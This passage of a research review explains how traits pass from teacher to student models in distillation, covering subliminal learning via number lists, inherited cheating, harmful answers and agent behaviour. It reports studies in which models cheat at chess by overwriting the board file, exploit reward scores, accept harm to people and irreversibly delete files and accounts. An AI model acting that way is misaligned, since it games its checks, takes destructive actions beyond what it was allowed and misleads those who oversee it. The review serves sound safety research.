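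The student's own mistakes can also survive distillation, because a teacher often continues the student's wrong reasoning. *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested training that consists mostly of such cases. It distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 1,034 mathematics problems that the student solved at most 75% of the time.

The student's accuracy on a separate competition test fell in all five main set-ups, although its probabilities moved closer to the teacher's throughout training. The student was capable of doing better, since showing it a worked solution raised its accuracy by 26.9 percentage points on a sample of 116 problems that it did not reliably solve.

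The size of the drop is very uncertain. The test had only 30 problems, and three runs of one set-up changed accuracy by −20.0, −6.7 and 0 points. The five main set-ups give p = 0.063. Yang and colleagues report a significant result (p = 0.0078) by adding three more set-ups that also did worse, but one of those had no teacher and another copied reference solutions.

The same training program raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, so the program itself works. Those runs differed in both the student and the difficulty of the problems, so they don't show which made the difference.

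### Habits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can look for mistakes in the teacher's answers, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that some traits pass to a student through data unrelated to those traits. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more often than it had before training. Students trained on numbers, code or worked reasoning from a misaligned teacher also became misaligned, meaning they gave harmful or deceptive answers.

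The animal preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same starting model, but not, for example, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A toy example shows why the starting model matters. Suppose a single weight *w* controls both a model's preference for owls and the number it writes, which is 3*w*. The starting model has *w* = 1 and writes 3. Making the teacher prefer owls raises its *w* to 2, so it writes 6. A student that starts at *w* = 1 and learns to write 6 must also move to *w* = 2, which gives it the same preference for owls. In a student with a different structure, another weight may control the number, so the student can learn to write 6 without any change in its preference for owls.

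The theory is similar for real models, which have billions of weights. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any data also tends to move the student towards the teacher's other traits. The theory assumes a single training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines training over many steps in small networks that classify handwritten digits.

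The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's weights fixed and learning a small add-on to them. Animal preferences passed to students most strongly when the add-on was medium-sized, and did not pass on when all the weights were trained. The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, students mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers with the same prompt as in training and 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

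The newer experiments on cheating and harmful behaviour also trained add-ons instead of the full models. They show that a student can pick up such behaviour from its teacher, but not how often this happens in full-scale training.

### Cheating and harmful behaviour

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether a student inherits cheating. Its models played chess against a program so strong that they could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stores the board. The researchers searched for a change to the teacher's internal activity that would make it cheat, rewarding changes that led to wins and more serious cheating. With the resulting change, the teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6% of its games.

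The teacher then continued 100,000 lists of numbers, and three students from the same starting model learned to match its probabilities for each next token. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average and won 43.2% of games. The starting model tried to cheat in 10.9%. Students of unchanged or randomly changed teachers tried in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone doesn't lead to cheating. Each student played only 64 games, but the three students tried to cheat at similar rates of 50.0%, 62.5% and 62.5%.

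Dubiński and colleagues also found that a student can pick up a habit together with the condition that triggers it. Their teacher answered in French if the question contained a woman's name. Students trained on numbers it generated answered in French in 23.5% of such cases and never in others. A student also picked up part of its teacher's skill at counting letters. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student from another model family didn't improve.

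A teacher can pass on harmful behaviour without writing any of the training text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers to give bad medical or sports answers, then used them to train students on harmless material. The teachers gave harmful but coherent answers 83.3% of the time, up from 6.7% for the starting model. The table shows the students' rates.

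| How the student trained | General questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| On the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On its own answers, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| On the teacher's answers, matching all its probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

In the middle row, the training might only have reinforced harmful answers that the student already gave occasionally. To test this, Askin and colleagues removed such answers before each update, using another model from the same kind of experiment, and harmful behaviour passed on just as strongly. The choice of questions affected how much harmful behaviour the student picked up, and the teacher determined which kinds of task it appeared in. A well-behaved teacher also brought misaligned students back to nearly their original level.

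A student can sometimes pick up a teacher's fault even if the two didn't start from the same model. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one teacher, one more willing to risk harming people to reach its goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the students trained only on correct answers. The table shows how often students built from two other models then avoided the harmful option in unrelated workplace scenarios.

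| Student | Cautious teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

Part of the effect came from the about 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have continued differently. Leaving these out of training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the first student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for the second. Having another model reword the answers didn't remove the effect. Tang and Yen tried to undo it with further training. Training students to imitate example answers to safety-related prompts made them far less cautious. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made them more cautious, but students of the harm-accepting teacher were still less cautious than those of the unmodified teacher. The effect was weaker with a second family of teachers, and one student hardly showed it.

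Full sentences may convey a teacher's tendencies through word choice, which any model can learn, while lists of numbers may convey them only to a model that started from the same weights as the teacher. This would explain why Tang and Yen's students didn't need to share their teacher's starting weights, but nobody has tested it directly.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) come closest to studying agents that act. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, had it write plans for harmless tasks, discarded every plan that mentioned deletion, and trained a student on the rest. In a simulated environment where its actions took effect, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the starting model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions on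 the same tasks.

The results varied widely between runs. In a simpler test, three students chose a destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of cases. The filter may even have helped pass on the teacher's tendency to delete. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so the tasks left in the data depended on that tendency.

A student can learn to exploit its teacher's scores even when the teacher has no such habit itself. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students that start repeating themselves. A teacher given repetitive text also predicts more repetition, so the two models seem to agree. Sixteen repetitions were enough to reduce the measured difference between them by a factor of 63. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that some teachers give high scores to rare, defective answers, which training then makes common. Students recovered when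 the researchers excluded those answers.

### When students become teachers

None of these experiments continued for several generations, with each student teaching the next. A simple model shows what could happen. Let *p* be the share of decisions that a generation gets wrong, *e* the new errors that each round of copying adds, and *c* the share of errors that training on reward then removes:

$$p_{n+1} = (1-c)\,(p_n + e)$$

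Suppose the first teacher makes no errors and each generation of copying adds 2 percentage points to the error rate. If students only copy, *c* is 0 and the tenth student is wrong 20% of the time. If reward removes half of the errors in every generation, the error rate never rises above 2%. Even a modest correction stops errors from accumulating if it happens in every generation.

Park and colleagues' method is one link in such a chain. It uses one generation of a model to speed up the training of a larger successor, which also learns from reward. But, as with Sabbaghi and colleagues' method, the student learns nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward. This happened often in one of Park and colleagues' experiments, where most of a small student's answers were invalid.

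Inherited habits may fade without any correction, because students usually pick them up only in part. In Askin and colleagues' experiment with general questions, the teacher gave harmful answers more often than the starting model, and students trained only on its scores kept about 79% of that difference. If each later generation kept the same share, the rate of harmful answers would fall from 83% to about 30% after five generations. With mathematics problems, students kept only about 23% of the difference, so the rate would fall to about 11% after two generations. These figures are extrapolated from a single generation, and a student might pass on a habit more or less strongly than its teacher did.

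Training on reward discourages mistakes that lower a student's score, has no effect on habits that leave the score unchanged, such as a preference for owls, and strengthens habits that raise it. If Dubiński and colleagues' students had then trained on winning at chess, cheating would have been the only way to earn reward, and each generation would probably have cheated more.

Discarding examples of cheating may not be enough either. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work on realistic training pipelines in which filtering out episodes with reward exploitation did not remove the resulting misalignment. Using only the direction of a teacher's improvement can also pass on cheating. If the teacher learned to cheat during the training that improved it, the difference between its versions before and after that training includes the cheating. Park and colleagues' student would amplify the cheating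 only if its own reward also favoured it, while Yu and colleagues' student has no reward that could counteract it.

### Agents that exchange only actions

The evidence on weak-to-strong training, failed teachers and inherited habits comes almost entirely from language models. None of these studies involved agents that send each other only the names of actions, as in Pac-Man. Dang and colleagues' students did learn to act, but they trained on plans that the teacher wrote in words.

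Hidden habits probably pass less easily through action advice. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the student had to learn an arbitrary mathematical function from unrelated text. It partly succeeded when it trained on the teacher's probabilities, but when it trained only on the teacher's chosen words, it learned the answer format and nothing about the function. The habit of answering in French did pass through the chosen numbers alone, but this took 50 times as much data. A teacher that names one action at a time, and only 1,000 times, sends far less data. Its student also usually starts from its own untrained weights instead of the teacher's.

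Open exploitation of the reward can pass to the student because the advice itself contains it. A teacher in the corridor task that had learned to collect the bonus by walking back and forth would advise the student to do the same. A student with the same reward would earn the bonus by following this advice, so testing the advice against its reward, which protects it from ordinary mistakes, would reinforce this one.
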